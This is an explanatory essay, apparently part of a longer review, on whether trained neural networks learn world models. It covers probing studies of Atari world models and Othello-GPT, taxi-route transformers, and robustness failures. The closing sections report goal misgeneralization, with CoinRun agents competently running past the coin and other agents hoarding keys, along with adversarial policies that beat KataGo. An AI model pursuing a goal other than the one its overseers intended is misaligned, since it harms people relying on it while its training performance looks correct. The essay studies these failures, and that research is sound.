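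The experiment changed the prompt but not the model's training, so it can't show what reward training does. Halvagal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is unknown whether and how such training changes a language model's representations. To find out, researchers could probe one model before and after reward training, using the same prompts. A probe fitted before training and applied afterwards would show whether the information is still in the same form. If that probe fails, a newly fitted one would show whether the model has lost the information or only rearranged it. A second copy of the model, given the same amount of further training on text, would show how much of the change comes from the reward rather than from further training of any kind.

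## What networks trained to predict keep, and how closely their structure matches the world

The delivery reward gives the robot no reason to track the fountain, but training on prediction could. Suppose the owner trains a network to predict the next camera picture from the present one and the robot's action. The network compresses the present picture into a latent state, then predicts from only that state and the action. Its loss at each step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the latent state leaves out the fountain's phase, the best the network can do is give each phase a probability of 1/8, which adds 3 bits to the loss at every step. If the latent state includes the phase and the network has learned the cycle, the fountain adds nothing to the loss.

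Prediction also teaches the network how reliable the button is. If it gives a probability q to a shut door opening after a press, its expected loss is

−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.9, at 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit at q = 0.5. But the best delivery policy presses the button whatever its reliability.

The same loss can make a small network keep the wrong variable. Leaving out the door raises the loss by at most 1 bit per step, because the door has only two states, while leaving out the phase raises it by 3 bits. A network with too little capacity for both would predict better by keeping the phase, although the robot needs to know the door's state.

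If the fountain's phases came in random order, knowing the current phase would not help predict the next one. But many world models are also trained to reconstruct the current picture from the latent state, which pushes them to store even details that don't help with prediction. Neither prediction nor reconstruction pushes a network to represent something that never affects the picture, such as whether a sealed parcel is wet inside.

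### Two models of Atari games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines the internals of two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that have learned to predict the screen in Breakout and Pong. An agent can practise inside such a model instead of in the real game. IRIS converts each picture into a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, and a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, predicts the next symbols. DIAMOND generates the next picture by starting from noise and gradually removing it.

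Zhang recorded each model's activations on 10,000 frames per game, took the true positions of the objects from the game's memory, and fitted linear and nonlinear probes. The score for each probe is

R² = 1 − (probe's mean squared error) / (variance of the variable).

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. The table gives the best result from any layer for Breakout.

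| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball is a better test because the same probe fails on it completely. In Pong, which is visually simpler, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

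In IRIS, most of the information about the ball's position comes from compressing pictures. A probe of the part that turns a picture into symbols already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised that only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how the game changes over time, which a probe of single frames can't fully measure. Zhang did not probe for the ball's speed, which a model needs to predict where the ball will go. The results therefore show that IRIS represents the game's state, but not that it has learned an accurate transition function.

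Results also depend on the layer and the probe. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. A researcher who used only linear probes on that layer might have concluded that the model no longer represented the ball's position.

To test whether IRIS uses the representations that the probes found, Zhang shifted the activations of one layer along each probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that it does. But the experiment measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it. Zhang also reports no comparison with shifts in random directions, which might produce the same correlation. The edits to the Sokoban agent are much stronger evidence because they made the agent take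 a particular route.

Every variable in Zhang's study is related to the reward, even the score, which correlates with the number of bricks destroyed. The results show that networks trained to predict pictures keep track of the objects that matter in a game, but not whether they also keep track of things the reward ignores.

### Models that filter out distractions

Engineers' efforts to prevent this are better evidence that it happens. To save capacity, researchers have designed models that separate a moving background from the task. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes several, including Denoised MDPs (2022), a method that classifies information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is related to the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's owner pays a bonus whenever it rains, and the fountain sometimes soaks parcels that nobody minds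 getting wet. The four kinds of information are then as follows.

| | The robot can affect it | The robot can't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the reward | position, door | rain |
| Unrelated to the reward | wetness of the parcel | phase of the fountain |

Denoised MDPs treats only the top left cell as useful. Leaving out the rain does no harm, because the bonus is the same whatever the robot does. But an uncontrollable variable is safe to discard only if it has no influence on the things the agent does control. If a caretaker shut the door every day at noon, the robot would have to get through before then, and it would plan worse with a model that left him out, even though it can't control him.

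TIA (2021) trains two models, one for the task and one for the distractions. Together they reconstruct each image, with a mask that determines which model accounts for each part. DreamerPro (2022) does not reconstruct images, which removes the main reason to store the background.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, which proposes a rival method, reports that Denoised MDPs succeeds in separating relevant from irrelevant information but performs only moderately in distracting scenes, with results that vary a lot between runs. The paper also finds that models trained by hiding parts of the picture often overlook information the task needs. Work on the problem has continued with *MInCo* (2025), on conflicts between kinds of information in distracting scenes, and *CausalDreamer* (2026), on separating the factors in a model's latent state.

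A successful filter puts the robot back where reward training left it, with a model that is useless for catching a cup of water.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

A network can keep the right variables and still fail to match the world's structure. Board games are convenient for testing whether the structure matches, because researchers know the exact rules and can calculate the true state after any sequence of moves.

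Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without the board or the rules. It was not trained to predict the discs' colours, but which moves are legal depends on them.

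The researchers trained one copy on random legal games and another on championship games. They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error from any layer.

| Network | Predicts an illegal move | Linear probe's error | Nonlinear probe's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
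| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorizing games can't explain the result. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every random game that began with one of them from the training data, the network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes did badly at classifying discs as black or white because the network apparently records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted linear probes to the same network using these "mine" and "yours" labels and reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white. To turn "mine" into "black", a probe has to reverse its answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher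 defined the variable differently from how the network encodes it.

Both groups also edited the representation of the board inside the network trained on random games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 errors per position (wrong and missing moves combined), compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game could produce, it made 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by simply adding the probe's direction to the activations, and 0.02 when they erased a disc instead of changing its colour.

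These edits are more conclusive than Zhang's because they produce the specific moves that the new board allows. The network therefore uses its representation of the board, and can do so even for boards it has not encountered before.

### Why the championship network had a worse board

The championship network learned to predict the next moves of expert players, and the other network learned to predict those of random players in the same way. Neither was rewarded for winning, although in the debate about whether reward training removes a network's record of the board, people have cited the championship network as one trained to play well.

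The championship network also learned from far fewer games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million for the other network. That alone could have made its representation of the board less accurate, even if expert and random games were equally informative. Training a third network on 112,000 random games would make the comparison fairer. If its probe error rate were close to the championship network's 9.4%, the amount of data would explain most of the difference.

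Some evidence suggests that the two networks use the board differently. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured the effect on each network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was predicting good moves. The championship network would therefore benefit more from representing the whole board, which makes the shortage of data a more plausible explanation for its errors.

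### Many local rules

Some researchers accept that the network represents the board but doubt that it has learned the rules of Othello. A 2024 analysis concluded that the network computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one rule might change the colour of a disc at B1 when the opponent plays at A1 and already has a disc at C1. Every other row, column and diagonal would need a different rule, whereas a programmer would write one rule that applies to all of them.

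A game of Othello lasts up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. It has to work out the whole board from the list of moves in a few steps. Nanda and colleagues found some of the parts of the network that do this. After the first step of the first layer, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some components attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour, and editing that information changes its predictions.

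They also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, and this happens more often towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. The network still uses the board in the second half of the game, though. When Nanda and colleagues edited its representation of the board there, the predictions changed to match, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit.

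A large enough collection of local rules can give the right answer in every game, and whether it counts as a world model is then mostly a matter of definition. But in practice, the rules could be wrong for combinations of moves that seldom occur in training. To find these errors, researchers need to test the structure as a whole.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including larger ones such as LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Its unsupervised method matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and it found that the models had learned very similar features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small network. Again, this is evidence that the models represent the board, but it doesn't show how they compute it.

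### Merging and separating histories

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised a test that examines only which sequences a network's predictions allow, not its activations. The test is based on the principle that two histories allow the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same state.

In a version of the robot's corridor with no door, moving into an end wall is illegal. The robot starts at position 1, and a network reads a list of the robot's moves and predicts which moves are legal next. The histories "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both lead to position 3, so the network should treat them alike. The history "right" leads to position 2, from which the robot can move right three more times in a row, compared with two from position 3.

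| Network | "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" (same position) | "right" and "right, right" (different positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | allows two more moves right after both: correct | allows three more only after "right": correct |
| Allows both moves everywhere | allows two more after both: correct | allows three more after both: wrong |
| Counts moves to the right, ignores moves to the left | allows two more only after "right, right": wrong | allows three more only after "right": correct |

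The network that allows both moves everywhere encodes nothing about the corridor. But it would still pass the usual test, which checks whether a network predicts legal next moves, at positions 2, 3 and 4, where the robot can go either way. In a longer corridor, it would be right almost everywhere. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A network that always predicts that every column is available is right in more than 99% of states.

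They call the set of shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not from another the *boundary* between the two. Three moves to the right belong to the boundary between positions 2 and 3. Two scores follow from this:

- *compression*: how often the network finds no boundary between two histories that lead to the same state;
- *distinction recall*: how much of the true boundary between two different states the network reproduces.

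A separate precision score checks whether the network's boundaries between states are real. Networks give every move at least a tiny probability, so a move counted as possible if its probability was above 1%.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated three sets of routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. One set contained shortest paths, another shortest paths with simulated traffic, and the third random walks. The networks received each route as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east", without the map.

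After training, the researchers gave the networks new pairs of starting points and destinations. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a small probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
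|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| With simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks seem to have learned the map, judging by the older measures in the first two columns. But those trained on efficient routes failed both new tests, and detours at one turn in ten made almost all their journeys fail.

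The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions, adding a false street only when no true one could explain a turn. Even so, the map from the random-walk network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors by a network with the right map would not fully explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

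The network trained on shortest paths resembles an agent that has learned only from successful behaviour, because its data covered the best routes and little of what happens elsewhere. The random-walk network's routes were not selected in this way. That network was also larger and had more data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million. But the network trained with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million routes, yet did no better than the shortest-path network, which suggests that the variety of routes mattered more than their number.

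Compression is a strict measure, however, because a single disagreement among the 30 continuations sampled for each pair of histories counted as a failure. The random-walk network failed this test half the time but still handled nearly all detours, even when they occurred at half of the turns. A network's structure can evidently have flaws that seldom matter in practice.

In Othello, the network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall, so whatever local rules it uses, together they closely approximate the true game. The network trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship network completed only 5%.

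Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but when two sets of clues were equivalent, it recognized this only 21% of the time. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters did best on that measure, at 53%. These models are now far behind the leading ones, so the results show only that a model can solve puzzles well without making consistent judgements.

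### Orbits without gravity

A network may also have a good internal structure for the task it learned and fail to use it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

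where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that represented orbits in Newton's terms should have needed only a few examples. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions in five different samples of solar systems, and found a different meaningless law each time. In three of the five laws, the force didn't depend on distance. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

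The network hardly needed to represent a planet's mass to predict the orbits. Mass affects the force, but in the simulation a planet has at most about 1/500 of its star's mass, so even the heaviest would change its own orbital period by only about 0.1%. To partly allow for this, the researchers repeated the experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses and included two known forces from each test orbit in the further training. The network then mainly had to learn how force changes with distance, but it still produced a meaningless law.

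The network may not have represented the distances and velocities, or it may have represented them in a form that the further training didn't use, just as the language model could recite a codebook but not use it. A probe for these quantities could help distinguish the two cases.

Vafa and colleagues developed a general version of this test. They assign an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, to each state and train the network further on a few labelled histories. They check whether it gives the same label to other histories that lead to the same state, and whether, across many such labellings, it separates different states. A score of 1 is perfect on both. One of their environments is a line of five positions, much like the corridor. A transformer that always predicted legal moves scored only 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions.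 An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, no better than the 0.71 of one that started from random weights. The nearly perfect results of the earlier study don't necessarily conflict with this, because that study tested legal moves, which the network had learned to predict. The later test uses arbitrary labels, so the network has to use the board as a basis for something new.

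The Othello networks tended to give similar labels to different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered enough of the board for their original task. A prediction objective therefore doesn't guarantee a complete model either. It favours distinctions that affect the predictions, just as a reward objective favours those that affect reward. The labelling test is somewhat artificial, since real tasks don't label boards at random. But the networks that did better on it also did better at learning natural features of the board, such as which player has more discs.

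### The same outputs from a different internal order

All these tests can miss differences between networks that behave identically. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are *fractured* and *entangled*. A fractured representation splits information that belongs together into redundant pieces, and an entangled one lets behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other.

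Suppose one robot stores a single estimate of the button's reliability and uses it for every goal. A second robot keeps separate estimates for goals in each phase of the fountain. If all eight estimates are 0.9, the two robots make the same choices. But the second robot's knowledge of the button is fractured, and it is also entangled if learning more about the fountain would change how the robot handles the door. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on this hypothesis, describes such networks as equivalent on ordinary data but different once someone intervenes.

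In a related experiment, *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) measured false links in networks trained to predict the next state in eight simulated robot tasks. The researchers used the simulator to calculate how much each variable in the next state depends on each variable in the present one. Few of these links are always absent in the true dynamics, but some disappear temporarily. For instance, a finger affects a spinning object only while touching it. The trained networks reproduced almost none of these absences. Penalizing false links during training increased the number of correctly absent links, but that number remained far below the true one. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the false links. Some of them may have been too weak to matter over one step, though the researchers expect the resulting errors to build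 up over many steps.

Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that representations improve as networks get larger. An optimist could object that Pandaram and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers, which can't test a claim about size. Othello-GPT also counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Changing its activations along a single direction for each square is enough to change its moves as the rules require, and Yuan and Søgaard found similar features in seven quite different models. But a network could represent the board in an orderly way and still compute it in a disorderly way, as the local rules suggest.

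The hypothesis is easier to test on knowledge that a network should apply in several places. The owner could replace the robot's button with a worse one and let the robot practise only while the fountain is in phase 4. If the robot has a single estimate of how good the button is, its choices would then improve in all eight phases. If it has a separate estimate for each phase, its choices would improve only in phase 4, and in the other phases it would act as if it still had the old button.

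## Why a policy can look correct and fail when the environment changes

Training shows what an agent does only in the situations that training contains. Different rules can produce the same behaviour in all of those situations but not in others, so even perfect behaviour in training can't establish which rule an agent follows. Researchers have found trained networks that relied on the wrong rule, including programs that play games far better than any human.

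### Four rules with the same score

Take the robot that chooses each morning between the corridor and a detour outdoors, but suppose that its camera shows both the door and the lamp. The door is open on 70% of mornings, and the lamp always matches it. The corridor pays 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, while the detour always pays 0.6. A robot that takes the corridor exactly when the door is open earns an average of

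0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

A robot that takes the corridor exactly when the lamp is lit makes the same choice every morning, so it also earns 0.88.

Now a fault makes the lamp light up at random on half of all mornings, whatever the state of the door. The robot that reads the lamp takes the corridor on those mornings and finds the door open 70% of the time, so it earns

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65.

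It would earn more, 0.70, by ignoring the lamp and always trying the door. The robot that reads the door still earns 0.88.

Two other rules are also consistent with training. The door and the lamp have four combinations, and only two occur in training. A policy must also choose a route for the other two, and training never tests those choices.

| Takes the corridor when | Average in training | Average after the fault |
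|---|---|---|
| the door is open | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| the door is open or the lamp is lit | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| the door is open and the lamp is lit | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| the lamp is lit | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The reward doesn't distinguish between these rules, so which one the robot learns depends on factors such as its network's starting weights and how easy each feature is to detect. A bright lamp may be easier to detect than a door.

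The lower score also doesn't explain why the robot fails. Three quite different robots would earn 0.65 after the fault:

- a robot that has no representation of the door and acts on the lamp;
- a robot that represents the door correctly but still acts on the lamp;
- a robot that acts on its representation of the door, but the flickering lamp dazzles its camera, so it reads "open" on a random half of mornings.

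The tests described earlier could distinguish these robots. On mornings when the lamp does not match the door's state, a probe would detect the true state only in the robot that represents it without using it. Editing the representation of the door would change the route only in the robot with the dazzled camera. Studies of real failures have seldom run both tests, so which explanations they can rule out depends mostly on what the researchers changed.

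### Atari games with small changes

The Atari game Pong contains a close counterpart to the lamp. Two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered the game by overwriting parts of its memory as it ran. In their version, the ball moves as before, but the opponent stands still after returning it until the agent has hit it back.

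They made similar changes to other games and tested agents trained with PPO, along with at least three people per game. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Game and change | Agent: original game | Agent: changed game | Agent trained on the changed game | People: original game | People: changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
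| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pacman: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong agents went from winning easily to losing heavily, although random play scored even lower, at −20.1. The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents trained without enemies also scored 0. They never reached the goal and so were never rewarded for it. The original agents may likewise have scored 0 because they had never learned to reach the goal, rather than because they relied on a misleading cue.

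A fall in score is hard to interpret if the change makes the game more difficult, as it seems to have done in Boxing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make games easier. In Freeway, for example, the cars stop moving, so crossing the road is trivial. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version. Their scores rose with the change in 13 games and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods tested, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

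The researchers chose these 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the changed versions, so the results don't show how common such failures are. But every type of agent also did worse on average across a larger set of about 30 changes to 17 games. IMPALA's average still stayed above the human level, so a large drop doesn't always leave an agent with a poor score.

Some of the agents, called *object-centric*, first turn the picture into a list of objects with properties such as position and size, then use that list to choose an action. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, which suggests that agents working from pixels failed on those changes because of perception. But most changes to how a game works hurt the object-centric agents too, so better perception alone would not solve the problem.

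Pong is the clearest case. Changing the opponent's behaviour doesn't change how the ball looks, and Blüml and colleagues report earlier work in which agents given symbolic descriptions of the game, including the ball's position, also relied on the opponent's paddle. Neither poor perception nor a missing variable can explain those agents' mistake. For agents that learn from pixels, the experiment doesn't establish whether the network represents the ball's height without using it or never computes it accurately.

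Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, don't settle this either. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played in the intended way. They show that the ball affects the action, but not what the network computes from it.

The evidence from Blüml and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand. Each agent had trained on one version of one game, in which following the paddle worked, and nothing in its reward favoured watching the ball. The people the agents were compared with had also spent their lives learning about moving objects before they first saw Pong.

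### Go programs and rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This second program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

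KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The attacking program won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Yet amateurs can beat the attacking program. For most of each game it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost its ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacking program's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

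KataGo's failure comes from the neural network that evaluates positions and selects which continuations to search. Missing information or a wrong transition function can't explain it, because KataGo receives the exact position of every stone and its search applies the true rules of Go. An agent can therefore have an exact model of what each move does and still fail because it misjudges where a series of moves will lead.

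David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo, pointed out in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that it consistently fails on problems with a large ring of stones but solves similar problems without one. In a comment on *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, he suggested that the network may have learned a rule that works on branching groups but not on rings. Such a rule would need less memory than the correct one, and it would seldom lose a game because large rings are rare in play. He presented this as a hypothesis without direct evidence.

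A simple way of counting liberties shows how this could happen. Suppose each stone repeatedly passes a running count to its neighbours in both directions, adding any liberties of its own. In a line of 12 stones with one liberty between them, every stone ends up with the correct total of one. In a ring of 12, the count keeps circulating because there is no end to stop it. After 24 steps, the liberty has gone round twice in each direction, so a stone elsewhere in the ring has a total of four. The opponent could capture the group on the next move, but by this count it looks safe. To avoid the error, the method would have to record which stones it had already counted.

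KataGo evidently processes rings of stones differently from other groups, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) may go too far when they write, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that such programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels (groups of units) differed strongly in layer 26. Training on the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. Nobody has shown whether the network represents a ring as a ring or just calculates something about it incorrectly.

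### Attempts to repair the Go programs

The failure has been hard to fix. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions with dangerous rings. A network from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original attack. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

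Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first row of the table is a later KataGo network that had more of the same training. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The figures show how often the defended program, using 65,536 visits per move, lost to a newly trained attacker.

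| Defence | Games lost |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

The transformer result shows that using a convolutional network is not the cause, although a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because 18% of the practice games in the nine-round defence were against an attacker, and the resulting network usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But it didn't learn a rule that covered new kinds of ring, even though the differences between the rings seem minor to people.

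Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Their defence was limited because producing attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger than all its earlier models. Greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show that they handle rings correctly, because KataGo was already superhuman when the attack first beat it.

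### An agent that keeps its skill but misses the coin

Changing an environment can also reveal that an agent has learned a different goal from the one its reward specifies. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

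*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and compared the agent with a simple policy that only moves or jumps to the right. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the simple policy 55.50%. The small difference suggests that the agent mostly ran into the coin by accident, and that it did slightly better because it avoided obstacles. Without the comparison, the 59% score could be mistaken for that of an agent that looked for the coin and sometimes failed.

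Langosco and colleagues distinguish *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a loss of capability. They compare capability to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding the reward. An agent could therefore model the obstacles well and still earn little reward after the environment changes, so its score is a poor measure of its world model.

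The researchers also examined the agent's actor and critic separately. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin, which was the only source of reward.

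The agent could still see and avoid obstacles, so these results rule out a general failure of perception. They don't show whether the network represents a coin in an unfamiliar place. It might recognize the coin without using that information, or it might have learned to detect coins only next to the end wall. Under a baseline that Langosco and colleagues calculated differently, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior. Probing the network for the coin's position would help settle whether it represents coins in unfamiliar places.

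In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, as if it preferred colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces such preferences to the colour channel a network happens to use to detect its target. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, but pure red appears only in the red channel. An agent that looks for its target in the green channel would see the gem and miss the red line, so it can appear to prefer one goal when it has failed to detect the other.

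A third task involved an upstream variable. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had evidently learned to seek keys, but not that a key is worth having only if there is a chest left to open. Learning this would not have raised its score in training.

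### Wider training

Failures like these become less common when training is more varied, as with the random walks that helped one of the taxi networks cope with detours. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of agents that ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere in the level. In the terms of *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), such an agent intends to get the coin, because it stops heading for the end of the level if the coin is right in front of it, while the agent trained with a fixed coin keeps going.

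A few exceptions can be enough for training to favor a robot that reads the door over one that reads the lamp. If the lamp lights at random on 2% of training mornings, the robot that reads the lamp earns 0.8754 on average and the one that reads the door earns 0.88. The difference is small, but without the exceptions both robots would earn the same.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents improved, but they kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the area was quite large. In Go, the network was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack even after training on thousands of games against attackers.

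Training also has to vary the right variable. CoinRun's levels differed in layout and obstacles, so the agents learned to jump and dodge in places they had never seen. They didn't learn to look for the coin, because its position never varied. The theorem on the causes of the reward assumes an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and real training sets rarely include anything close to that range of changes.

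An agent may be able to use data from a new environment without any new rewards. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent collect images from 50 levels with the coin in random places, then used the images to generate two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. After a person chose between the two, further training raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both rewards, without a person choosing, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The researchers worked partly for a company that owns the method, and they didn't publish the algorithm, so others can't easily check the result.

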